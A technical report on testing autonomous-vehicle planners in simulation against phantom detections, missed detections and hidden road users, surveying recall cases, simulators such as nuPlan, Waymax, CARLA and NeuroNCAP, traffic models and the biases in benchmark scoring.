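# Testing self-driving planners in simulation against phantom, missed and hidden road users

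## How perception errors and hidden road users affect a planner

Most self-driving vehicles detect what is around them and choose where to go in separate stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) scan the road. Perception software combines their readings into an object list, which gives the position, size, speed and class (such as "car" or "pedestrian") of each nearby road user. The planner uses this list, usually with a map and a route, to choose the vehicle's path and speed. A controller then turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle to distinguish it from the traffic around it.

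A planner of this kind has no other access to the road. If the list contains a car, the planner makes room for it, whether or not a car is there. A sound planner can therefore brake hard on an empty road, or drive into a stopped truck, because its input was wrong. Trying this out on purpose in real traffic would be far too dangerous, as Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out, so testers feed planners flawed lists in simulation instead. (An end-to-end planner, a learned network that goes straight from raw sensor data to a path or to control commands, may have no object list to alter, and testers have to tamper with the sensor data.)

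### Errors in the object list

A phantom, or false positive, is an object in the list that does not exist in the world. A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when the list omits a real object that is in view.

Perception software can also detect a real object but get its position, speed or class wrong. A camera that has slipped in its mount gives wrong positions, and the error grows with distance. A turn of 5 degrees shifts the measured position of a car 50 metres away by more than four metres, which is more than the width of a traffic lane. A wrong speed makes it harder for the planner to predict where the object will be a few seconds later. So does a wrong class, since pedestrians, cyclists and cars move differently.

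Delay is a separate fault, because a late list of road users may be accurate in every entry but out of date. Nascimento and colleagues tested delays of about 0.29 and 0.58 seconds in traffic that reached 54 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 4.4 metres during the shorter delay and 8.7 metres during the longer one.

Their experiment gives some idea of how much each error matters for one simple planner. The ego vehicle had to cross a junction without traffic lights, through a stream of five cars that had right of way. Its planner looked for a gap between the cars and adjusted the vehicle's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap. The team ran the crossing 8,695 times with ordinary sensor noise and 9,661 times with an extra error inserted between perception and planner. About 1% of the ordinary runs ended in a collision, and the inserted errors roughly tripled the odds of one.

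Missed detections raised the odds of a collision the most, multiplying them by 5.2. A blind region, in which every car in one slice of the view vanished, multiplied them by 4.9, a rotated camera by 2.5, phantoms by 2.2 and delay by 1.8. Misjudging every car's distance by the same proportion had no statistically clear effect on collisions, though it brought the ego vehicle closer to the other cars.

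This ranking depends on the test setup and may not hold elsewhere. The scene had no car behind the ego vehicle, so braking for a phantom could not cause a rear-end crash, which is the usual danger. A run in which the ego vehicle waited at the junction forever also counted as collision-free. The team chose how often each error occurred and how large it was, and different choices would have changed the odds.

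### Road users that no sensor can see

Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van. No sensor has a line of sight to the child, so the object list contains only the van. That entry is correct, but the list is incomplete, and a better detector would not help because it could not see the child either. If the ego vehicle passes the van too fast to stop, the fault lies in the planner's choice of speed. A cautious planner slows down near such places or edges forward to get a better view.

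The two problems also call for different tests. To imitate a missed detection, a tester deletes an entry from the object list but leaves the object in the simulated world. To test a planner against a hidden road user, the tester has to build a scene in which a van or a wall blocks the view, and let the road user enter the list once the line of sight opens. The junction simulator of Nascimento and colleagues does both. In every test, a visibility filter keeps only the parts of each object that the ego vehicle could see. The blind region also removes cars that working sensors would have detected.

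### Three meanings of "phantom"

The word "phantom" often causes confusion because three groups of researchers use it differently. In perception research, it means a false detection. In security research, it can mean the trick that produces a false detection, such as a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road or a forged lidar signal. In work on blind corners, it may mean an imaginary pedestrian or car that a cautious planner deliberately places in an unseen area to make sure it could stop if someone were there.

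Braking for a false detection is a failure, but slowing down for a pedestrian who might be hidden at a blind corner may be what a good driver would do, so tests should judge the two differently. In the rest of this report, "phantom" means only a false detection, "attack" means the security trick, and "assumed hidden agent" means a road user that a cautious planner assumes may be out of sight.

Journalists and car owners also use "phantom braking" to mean any hard stop without a visible reason. The cases below show that some of these stops are not caused by phantoms, so "needless braking" is the safer term.

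### Open loop, closed loop and the car behind

How much a test can reveal about any of these errors depends on what happens after the planner makes its plan. Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 54 km/h (15 m/s) on a clear road, with another car 20 metres behind. A phantom appears ahead, and the planner plans a firm stop, decelerating at 6 m/s².

In an open-loop test, the plan does not affect what happens next. The scene comes from a recorded drive, and the tester compares the plan with what the recorded driver did. Here the driver did not brake, so a plan to brake for the phantom scores poorly, but the ego vehicle still follows its recorded path at 54 km/h. The test takes few resources and shows that the planner reacted to the phantom. However, the tester cannot learn from it whether the car behind would have hit the ego vehicle, or whether the planner would have released the brake a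 fifth of a second later if the phantom had disappeared.

In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle carries out the plan, stopping after two and a half seconds and just under 19 metres, and each new object list reflects its current position. Nascimento and colleagues ran their tests this way, with the simulator and planner exchanging data about every 15 milliseconds.

Whether the car behind hits the ego vehicle now depends on how the simulator moves other traffic. Under log replay, all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. The car behind therefore hits the stationary ego vehicle at 54 km/h, a crash that a real driver would very probably have avoided or at least made less severe. Reactive traffic replaces the recording with a model of a driver who responds. If the modelled driver starts braking after one second, as hard as the ego vehicle did, the car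 stops five metres short. If the driver takes one and a half seconds to start braking, the car hits the ego vehicle at about 20 km/h.

The same phantom and planner can produce a severe crash, a minor one or none, depending on the reaction time assumed for another road user. Log replay is less of a problem when the danger is a parked car ahead, because a parked car does not react.

### Failures on real roads

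Both kinds of failure, needless braking and missed objects, appear in official documents. Most of the US documents come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. Many concern driver assistance in ordinary cars and trucks rather than driverless vehicles, but both use sensor data to control the brakes in much the same way.

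The clearest possible case of phantoms comes from an investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), the trucks' emergency braking "may inaccurately identify an object" and command an unexpected stop. The agency reviewed 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash and one a death. Daimler replied that the great majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about five miles per hour. Trucks of the same models and years with another braking system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims. This makes the reports more persuasive because it suggests the cause is the equipment rather than the roads or the drivers. But the reports were still allegations when NHTSA moved the case to a closer engineering analysis in October 2025.

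Needless braking can also happen when every object is real. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that hard braking by vehicles of Zoox, a robotaxi company, had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Zoox described two of these in its recall papers. In Las Vegas in April 2024, a test vehicle braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle ran into it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, as a motorcycle came up fast from behind and crossed the lane, the software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked, and the motorcycle struck the vehicle. In each case, the forecast or the response was wrong. Zoox told the regulator that in its preliminary view neither problem was a defect, but it recalled the software.

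Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) describes a similar but much larger case, covering 421,078 vehicles. Their emergency braking can engage earlier than the driver expects, because the camera software has cautious settings for objects ahead.

Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, shows how a defence against phantoms can make a car ignore real obstacles. In early 2024 two Fords using it hit stationary cars at night at more than 70 miles per hour, killing three people, and neither the drivers nor the vehicles braked. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) explains that false detections of stationary objects are possible at long range. Ford had therefore designed its cruise control not to respond to any reported stationary object when the car was travelling at 62 miles per hour or more. Such a rule filters out real stopped cars as well as phantoms.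 A missed detection could cause the same crash, so a tester has to find out whether the object list left out the stopped car or the software discarded the entry in order to know which part to fix.

The rule only partly explains the crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate, primarily blamed the drivers, who were both distracted. The one in Philadelphia was also drunk. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing cause in San Antonio, but not among the causes in Philadelphia. In both crashes, another car ahead of the Ford had swerved out of the way moments earlier. That car may well have hidden the stopped one for part of the approach. If so, the system ignored the stopped car after it came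 into view.

Driverless vehicles also miss things. In May 2025 an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) states that a vehicle at or near a standstill could start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it. Sometimes the manufacturer's account does not separate perception errors from planning errors. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) followed 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone, and attributes them to either the way the software detected the barrier or the way it responded.

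These complaint counts are not failure rates, because they don't include every failure or measure exposure, such as miles driven. For example, when NHTSA opened its investigation of needless braking in 695,000 Teslas, it had about 300 reports, followed by 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). The agency closed the case in July 2026 because it saw little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A software fix that Tesla released in early 2022 may explain the fall in reports, but owners may also have got used to the braking or stopped bothering to complain.

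Crash reports also have gaps. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in glare and airborne obscurants in which Tesla's more advanced driver assistance "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead. It warns that limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

A report also does not establish a cause. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) describes hard stops that injured people employed to test Waymo's vehicles. At least two of the stops had no clear reason. A phantom could explain them, but to confirm this an investigator would need the object list from the moment of braking and a reliable record of what was on the road. The NTSB complains that, without federal recording rules, data on what a driver assistance system detected before a crash remain inconsistent and are often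 unavailable to investigators. A simulator has both the true scene and the object list at every instant, so a tester can at least be certain whether the planner braked for something that was not there.

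## Choosing a simulator for planners that read object lists

To test a planner on phantoms or missed detections, a tester has to change the object list without changing the simulated world. By default, most planning simulators give the planner the true position, speed and size of every road user, so the tester has to write code that introduces errors into the list.

Most of these tools are object-level simulators, which move boxes around a map without producing camera images or laser readings. They are fast because they don't render sensor data (the next section covers simulators that do). *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) reports that Waymo's research simulator can run through 44,000 recorded scenes in under two minutes on a machine with eight graphics processors. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that object-level simulators cannot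 test perception. They can still show how a planner responds to perception errors if someone adds those errors to the simulation.

The table compares the main options, with "replay" short for log replay.

| Simulator | Planner's default input | Can the input change while the world stays the same? | Line of sight computed? | Do other vehicles react? | Scenarios | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
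| nuPlan | All labelled objects | With added code | No | Yes by rule, or replay | Val14: 1,090; Test14-hard: 280; InterPlan: 80 | One score from 0 to 100 |
| nuPlan-R | All labelled objects | With added code | No | Some do, using a learned model; the rest replay | Test14-random and Test14-hard | nuPlan score and two pass rates |
| Waymax | All objects | Yes, through a built-in function | Only if the tester adds it | Yes by rule, or replay | Over 100,000 | Separate results for collisions, leaving the road and progress |
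| MetaDrive | Simulated distance readings | With added code | Partly: readings stop at the first object | Yes by rule, or replay | Generated roads and imported recordings | Collisions, leaving the road and progress |
| CommonRoad | All objects in the scenario file | With added code | Only with an add-on | Only when linked to a traffic simulator | Public database and generated scenes | Depends on the study |
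| highway-env | Position and speed of the nearest vehicles | With added code | No | Yes, by rule | Generated roads | Reward for speed and avoiding collisions |
| CARLA with object input | All objects | With added code | No | Yes, by rule | Depends on the test suite | Depends on the test suite |

CARLA can render sensor data, but a planner can skip that step and read the positions of objects directly from the simulator.

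nuPlan, from the self-driving company Motional, is the most common base for recent planner tests. Its manual, which nuPlan (2023) released in May of that year, is old, but outside groups keep extending the software. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added more than 230 scenes in which language models decide what pedestrians and drivers do. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) used InterPlan's settings to build 80 tests with jaywalking pedestrians.

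CommonRoad is also in current use. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to find, edit and run CommonRoad scenarios, and it cites several tools from 2025 and 2026 that write CARLA scenes from plain-language descriptions. *V-Max* (2025) added ready-made observation functions and adversarial tests to Waymax. OnCue, a suite of hidden-road-user tests covered later, runs in MetaDrive. highway-env is useful for trying out an injection method, but its roads are too simple to support claims about city driving.

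### How nuPlan runs and scores a test

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a dataset of 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Software labelled the objects after each drive, when it could use later sensor readings to correct earlier ones, so the labels are cleaner than the object list a vehicle produces as it drives. The team also left out night and heavy rain, which would have made the labels worse. A planner tested in nuPlan therefore gets an unusually accurate object list in fairly easy conditions.

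Each test lasts 15 seconds. Ten times a second, the simulator passes the scene to the planner, a controller follows the planned path as closely as the vehicle's physics allow, and the simulator moves the other road users.

Val14 contains up to 100 scenes of each of 14 types, such as turns and lane changes. Test14-hard contains the 20 scenes of each type, out of 100, in which a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored worst. Any comparison on Test14-hard is therefore biased against PDM-Closed.

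InterPlan adds objects and people to recorded scenes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) describes eight types of test, with ten tests of each: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalking pedestrians, parked vehicles to edge around or overtake, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. The paper also explains why InterPlan doesn't just reuse difficult scenes from Val14. Of 51 candidates, seven contained noisy objects, 13 started in an unsafe state, and in eight the simulated traffic behaved unsafely. A false object left in a recording is not a phantom in this report's sense, because the simulator treats it as part of the world and a planner that drives through it has a collision.

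The nuPlan score has two parts. The first multiplies the results of four checks: no at-fault collision, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and making progress. A bad failure on any of these checks reduces the whole score to zero. The second part is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2).

A planner that brakes hard for a phantom, fails the comfort check and covers 80% of the expected distance scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 16, or 81 out of 100, if it does everything else perfectly. If the phantom stays and the ego vehicle covers less than a fifth of the distance the human driver did, the score is zero, the same as for a serious crash. The collision check applies only to crashes that are the ego vehicle's fault, so a tester who wants to measure the harm from needless braking should count every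 rear-end collision separately.

nuPlan's developers did try one perception error. They added random noise to the size, position and heading of detected objects, based on the difference between labels made after a drive and detections made during it. The score of one learned planner, UrbanDriver, fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. Since every real object stayed in the list and no false ones joined it, this small drop gives no information about phantoms or missed detections.

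### What the car behind does

The usual harm from needless braking is a rear-end collision, which a replayed car behind cannot brake to avoid.

In nuPlan's reactive mode, each car follows the centre of its lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It calculates acceleration from the car's speed v, the gap s to the vehicle in front, and Δv, the speed at which the gap is closing:

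acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (d / s)²]

d = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the car would reach on an empty road, and d is the gap it tries to keep. That gap is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in time T, and a margin that grows as the car closes in. The constants a and b are the car's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking rate. When the real gap falls well below d, the last term in the first equation becomes large and the car brakes.

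The formula does not include a reaction time. Suppose the car behind in that example uses IDM with a desired speed of 54 km/h, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a minimum distance of one metre, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². It responds at once, never brakes harder than about 5 m/s² and stops without contact, unlike the driver who took 1.5 seconds to react.

IDM traffic can therefore make a phantom look harmless when it would have caused a crash. Replay has the opposite bias. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes both biases in general terms, saying that replayed road users appear far more aggressive than real ones and that IDM drivers are "overly accommodating".

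In Waymax, Fu and colleagues trained a planner by trial and error among IDM cars, then tested it with both IDM and replayed cars. It crashed in 6.5% of scenes with IDM cars and 25% with replayed ones. The team attributes the difference to the planner having learned to rely on other cars stopping for it. A planner trained among replayed cars crashed less often in both tests, in 4.9% of scenes with IDM cars and 8.7% with replayed ones.

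IDM also simulates other cars poorly when a planner swerves to avoid a phantom. As Hagedorn and colleagues explain, an IDM car ignores vehicles in the next lane. It makes no room for an ego vehicle that is moving into its lane, then brakes too hard once the ego vehicle is in front of it. nuPlan applies IDM only to vehicles, and replays the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists because their behaviour is hard to model. If the ego vehicle stops early, a pedestrian who walked behind it in the recording may therefore walk into its side.

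nuPlan's developers warn that a planner that uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) may have an unfair advantage when the simulated traffic also uses IDM.

### Two learned traffic models disagree

Researchers have tried to solve these problems by replacing IDM with models trained on recorded traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART, a neural network that predicts traffic roughly as a language model predicts text. It chooses each vehicle's next short movement from a fixed set, based on the map and all the vehicles' recent movements. They ran 13 planners and the recorded human drive in both IDM and SMART traffic.

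On Val14, 12 of the 13 planners scored two to eight points lower with SMART. Planners that learned by imitating human drivers lost 5.2 points on average, compared with 2.0 for rule-based ones. On Test14-hard, the rule-based planners lost more, averaging 4.5 points compared with 2.8 for the imitation-trained ones. SMART barely changed the planners' ranking on either set. CaRL, which learned by trial and error in simulation, tied with PDM-Closed at 93 on Val14 without SMART and led it by one point with SMART.

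The ranking changed much more in InterPlan's lane changes in heavy traffic. PlanTF and DTPP scored highest with IDM cars, at 74 and 73, but fell to 42 and 24 with SMART cars. The simple IDM planner scored highest with SMART, at 53. There were only ten scenes, so a single failure could lower a planner's average by several points. Many of the lane changes were also nearly impossible, which favours a planner that stays in its lane.

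Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, also replaced IDM with a learned model, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Both teams tested several of the same planners on Test14-hard:

| | Hagedorn and colleagues: IDM → SMART | Peng and colleagues: IDM → nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 62 → 55 | 62 → 57 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
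| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 → 72 | 76 → 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |

PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points with SMART but loses to it by 8 in nuPlan-R. The scores with IDM traffic agree to within about a point, so the difference must come mostly from the learned traffic.

One likely reason is that nuPlan-R keeps traffic closer to the recording. Its model controls only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle, and the rest repeat their recorded motion. The human drive fits this traffic well, and its score rises by 17 points. Planners that imitate human drivers would benefit too. If so, part of their gain comes from the test's similarity to the original drive, and may not mean that they handle other drivers better.

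Neither study tested phantoms, and both models have features that could distort such a test. SMART updates its decisions every half second, so the car behind may take up to that long to respond to a sudden stop. This delay is a side effect of the software, though it is still shorter than many drivers' reaction times. SMART's vehicles follow recorded traffic far more closely than IDM's, with an average position error of 0.75 metres over eight seconds, against 9.6 metres. But both models get 0.48 on the part of the standard realism score that covers motion, such as speed and acceleration. SMART's advantage is in how its vehicles interact and keep to the road, so there is little evidence here that it brakes more like a human than IDM does.

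In nuPlan-R, only some vehicles react to the ego vehicle. The simulator chooses them by ranking vehicles on how close they are to the ego vehicle and how much their speed and direction differ from the ego vehicle's. A car following in the same lane at the same speed scores nothing for speed or direction, so it can qualify only by being close. If it does not qualify, it replays its recorded movement and cannot brake in response to the ego vehicle. Anyone running a phantom test in nuPlan-R should check that the car behind is reactive.

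Until a traffic model has been checked against real drivers' responses to sudden braking, it makes sense to run each phantom test in several kinds of traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) already does this for ordinary driving, reporting separate results for replay, IDM and SMART traffic. A tester could also add a reaction delay to the IDM car behind the ego vehicle and try several values. Learning that the ego vehicle is hit only when the delay exceeds, say, 1.2 seconds is more informative than a single collision rate.

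### New cities and disturbed motion

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer robustness benchmark built in nuPlan, but it does not test perception errors. It has two sets of tests. The first has 1,182 scenarios from San Francisco and four German cities, with many more pedestrians and cyclists than usual. None of the planners had been trained on these recordings.

With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed's score fell from 93 on Val14 to 48 on the new scenarios, Diffusion Planner's from 90 to 37 and PlanTF's from 84 to 34. CaRL did best, falling from 94 to 73. PDM-Closed lost points mainly because it made too little progress. Diffusion Planner had the most collisions.

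These scores depend partly on the pass thresholds the team chose. The human drivers in the new recordings scored only about 65 under nuPlan's normal thresholds, so the team relaxed several of them. For example, it cut the minimum time to collision from one second to half a second. The human score then rose to about 90.

The benchmark also shows that the simulator itself can cause crashes. The recorded human drives had no at-fault collisions when the other vehicles were replayed, but they had one in 22% of the scenarios when IDM moved those vehicles. A recorded drive cannot adjust when IDM cars leave their original paths. Planners can, so this figure is little guide to how they would perform, but a collision in reactive traffic may still have nothing to do with the ego vehicle's judgement.

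The second set of tests disturbs the ego vehicle's acceleration and steering. One disturbance changes randomly at every step. The other drifts, so an error in one direction lasts about half a second, as it might in a crosswind. Under the strongest drift, CaRL still scored 87 on Val14 with replayed traffic, while PDM-Closed scored 70, Diffusion Planner 53 and PlanTF 43.

In all these tests, the planner receives a correct object list, but the vehicle does not move quite as the planner intended. Shift & Drift therefore tests execution errors, and CaRL's good results are not evidence that it would cope with phantoms or missed detections.

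### What the standard suites leave out

Val14, Test14-hard, InterPlan, nuPlan-R and Shift & Drift contain no tests with phantom road users and none in which a blocked view keeps a real road user out of the planner's input. The standard versions of Waymax, CommonRoad and highway-env also lack both kinds of test. InterPlan includes jaywalkers, but they aren't hidden from the planner, because nuPlan gives it every object in the scene, including a pedestrian standing behind a parked van.

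CARLA comes closer, since its public test scenarios include pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. However, these pedestrians are hidden only from planners that use the simulated sensors. If a planner reads the simulator's full object list, its input includes the pedestrian from the start, and the test becomes much easier. MetaDrive's default distance readings do account for blocked views, but a planner that needs an object list cannot use them directly.

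Phantoms are fairly simple to add to any of these simulators. The tester places code between the simulator and the planner that inserts false objects into each list. Waymax already supports this by letting users write their own observation function, which decides what each planner receives. In nuPlan, *Shea occlusion manager*, an add-on hosted by the University of Waterloo, works at the same point but removes objects from the scene history that the planner reads. Its settings include masks called "range", "wedge" and "shadow", which, judging by their names, cover distant objects, a slice of the view and the area behind an obstacle. The first two are closer to missed detections, while testing with hidden road users requires the third.

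Hidden road users have to exist in the simulated world, so masks alone are not enough to test for them. Most recordings come from sensors on a car and leave out anyone that car could not see. Canevaro and colleagues point out that a planner may leave the recorded path and enter an area that was out of view during the recording. The simulator treats that area as empty even if somebody was standing there, which makes the planner look safer than it is. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic models, has a similar gap. Its models are required to simulate only the road users present when the simulation takes over from the recording, so a child who comes into view two seconds later is missing.

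The recordings in Shift & Drift come from drones, which have a much more complete view of the street from above. As supplied, the benchmark passes all the recorded road users to the planner. With a line-of-sight filter, it could test planners on real cases of people hidden behind parked cars and walls.

CommonRoad is another option, since a tester can put a van and a pedestrian wherever the test requires. Road users in its scenarios normally follow fixed movements. Gao and colleagues change these movements by running the scene through SUMO, a traffic simulator, and saving the result. The edited traffic is still a recording and can't react to the planner, so a test of needless braking would need SUMO to keep running during the drive.

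## Testing planners that take in raw sensor data

An end-to-end planner works from camera images, sometimes with lidar or radar data, so a tester cannot give it an altered object list. Many of these planners do detect road users along the way, and two common reference networks, UniAD and VAD, output the objects they find. But Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2025) explain in *NeuroNCAP* that the stages inside these networks pass each other learned features, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning. If a tester deleted a pedestrian from the detections, the features could still carry most of the evidence that the pedestrian was there.

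To test a planner that takes in raw sensor data, the tester has to draw the hazard into that data. In a closed-loop test, the hazard has to be redrawn from every new position the ego vehicle reaches. A van in the picture hides whoever is behind it, so the test needs no separate line-of-sight filter. The main drawback is computing time. One video generator takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor to produce a 5.4-second clip from six cameras, while Waymax can run thousands of object-level scenes in seconds.

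### Game engines

CARLA, covered in the last section as a source of object lists, can also render a hand-built town and simulate camera, lidar and radar readings. Its tests are closed loop, because the simulator renders new images after every move the planner makes. The usual test suite, Bench2Drive, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation such as a merge or an emergency stop. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes it as closer to a training benchmark, because the planners were trained in the same towns.

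Bench2Drive measures planners by a driving score, which combines distance covered with penalties for infractions, and a success rate, which is the share of routes a planner completes without any infraction. VAD had a success rate of 15% in a comparison in *CLEAR* (2026).

A fault in the software around the planner can distort these scores. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller can override the planner's steering. It calculates the steering angle towards the next target point on the route, and uses that angle whenever it is smaller than the planner's own. Swerving around an obstacle takes a large angle, so the controller can replace the swerve with a gentle turn towards the route.

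The team switched this behaviour off and reran two planners on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20 out of 100, and its successes fell from three routes to none. VAD's score stayed at 52. A dummy planner that used no sensor data and drove towards the target points at a constant 5 m/s scored 49. Ten routes is a small sample, but a score of about 50 on this subset is poor evidence that a planner detected a hazard.

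Bench2Drive's comfort score favours planners that stand still. It measures the share of one-second periods in which the ride was smooth, and a stationary vehicle passes every time. Across eight planners, the score's correlation with time spent stationary was 0.97. A planner that stopped for a phantom and stayed there would therefore score well. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues propose scoring comfort per metre driven instead, which cuts the correlation to 0.06.

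### Scenes rebuilt from real drives

Game-engine images don't look quite real, and a planner trained on real footage may do badly with them for that reason alone. NeuroNCAP avoids this by learning how a real street looks from a recorded drive, using a neural radiance field, a network that can produce images of the scene from positions where there was no camera. The tester can remove the recorded cars or put one of them on a collision course.

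In this closed-loop test, a simple vehicle model moves the ego vehicle according to each plan, and the renderer then draws new camera images. Ljungbergh and colleagues built scenarios from 14 recordings in nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each. In each scenario, another car is stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side. If the ego vehicle does nothing, it crashes after about four seconds. The team ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes.

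Avoiding the crash earns five points. Otherwise the score is 4 × (1 − v / r), with a minimum of zero, where v is the impact speed and r is the impact speed if the planner had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns two points. The collision rates, in per cent, were:

| Planner | All | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only | 88.6 | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
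| UniAD with correction step | 68.7 | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| VAD, network only | 92.5 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| VAD with correction step | 50.7 | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Braking rule using UniAD's detections | 69.9 | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Braking rule using VAD's detections | 68.7 | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |

The correction step moves the planned path away from where the network predicts other road users will be. It usually helps, but it treats each point on the path separately and sometimes steers the ego vehicle into the other car. The braking rule keeps a constant speed until an object the network has detected is less than two seconds ahead, then brakes. It avoided more than 90% of the stationary cars. The networks that supplied the detections hit most of these cars, so their failures evidently came from planning rather than detection.

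NeuroNCAP has no pedestrians because its renderer cannot handle bodies that change shape. The other car follows a fixed path, and objects very close to the camera have visible flaws.

*HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a larger closed-loop suite with more than 400 scenarios from over 70 recordings. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw in real time. Other cars either follow the Intelligent Driver Model or drive aggressively at the ego vehicle. When a planner swerves, HUGSIM has to render the road from places the recording car never visited, and lane markings in such views tend to bend. It reduces this by forcing the road surface into flat patches. One weakness, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out, is that HUGSIM grades the path the planner proposes at each step rather than the one it drives.

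### Edited and generated video

The suites in this group change recorded footage without letting the ego vehicle leave its recorded path, so they are open loop.

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a nuScenes scene and changes the path of one car. A generative model proposes new paths, and a scoring function favours those that pass close to the ego vehicle without leaving the road or hitting anything. After several rounds of refinement, a video generator draws the scene for all six cameras. The team discards a scene if the recorded ego vehicle could not drive through it safely, so at least one safe path always exists. The resulting test set, Adv-nuSc, has 156 scenes and 6,115 samples, which are moments when the planner makes a three-second plan. On average, 1.0% to 7.1% of plans hit something, depending on the planner.

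These collision rates depend heavily on how the tester counts. In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked UniAD's plans on Challenger scenes ten times a second, counted a collision at any instant, and got a rate of 13.8%. Xu and colleagues had reported 7.0% for the full three seconds. Xie and colleagues used only 83 scenes and weighted them equally, which may explain part of the gap.

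RiskStage also generates its own scenes, but it keeps a scene only if the recorded drive would end in a collision and the search finds a way to avoid it. A planner that copies the human driver would therefore fail RiskStage, though it can pass Challenger.

For *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to add hazards, such as a blocked lane or a damaged road surface, to real nuScenes images, changing the rest of each image as little as possible. The benchmark has 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes, covering 21 tasks. The human driver's recorded path may pass through the added hazard, so the team scores each plan by its distance from the hazard instead of its similarity to that path.

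A plan scores zero for clearance if it enters the hazard area, one if it keeps the full required distance, and partial credit for anything in between. ST-P3 scored highest of the seven planners, at 21.03%. It entered the hazard area in 78.1% of cases, and when it stayed out, it kept about 96% of the required distance on average. The worst planner, DrivoR, entered the hazard area in 92.1% of cases.

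The edits shifted the planned positions by 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average, but the change was often too small or in the wrong direction. Some hazards may also have been impossible to avoid. The criteria for reviewing each edit covered realism, visibility and whether the conflict was clear, but not whether a car at that speed could still stop.

### Where open-loop and closed-loop results disagree

NAVSIM, another common benchmark for end-to-end planners, falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. According to *BLUE* (2026), the planner receives real sensor data once and produces a four-second plan. A simulated vehicle then follows the plan while all other traffic repeats its recorded movements. A newer version adds tests that start from disturbed positions, but the planner still cannot revise its plan. If a phantom appeared in the planner's only set of images, the vehicle would follow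 the resulting plan for four seconds, even if the phantom would have disappeared in the next frame.

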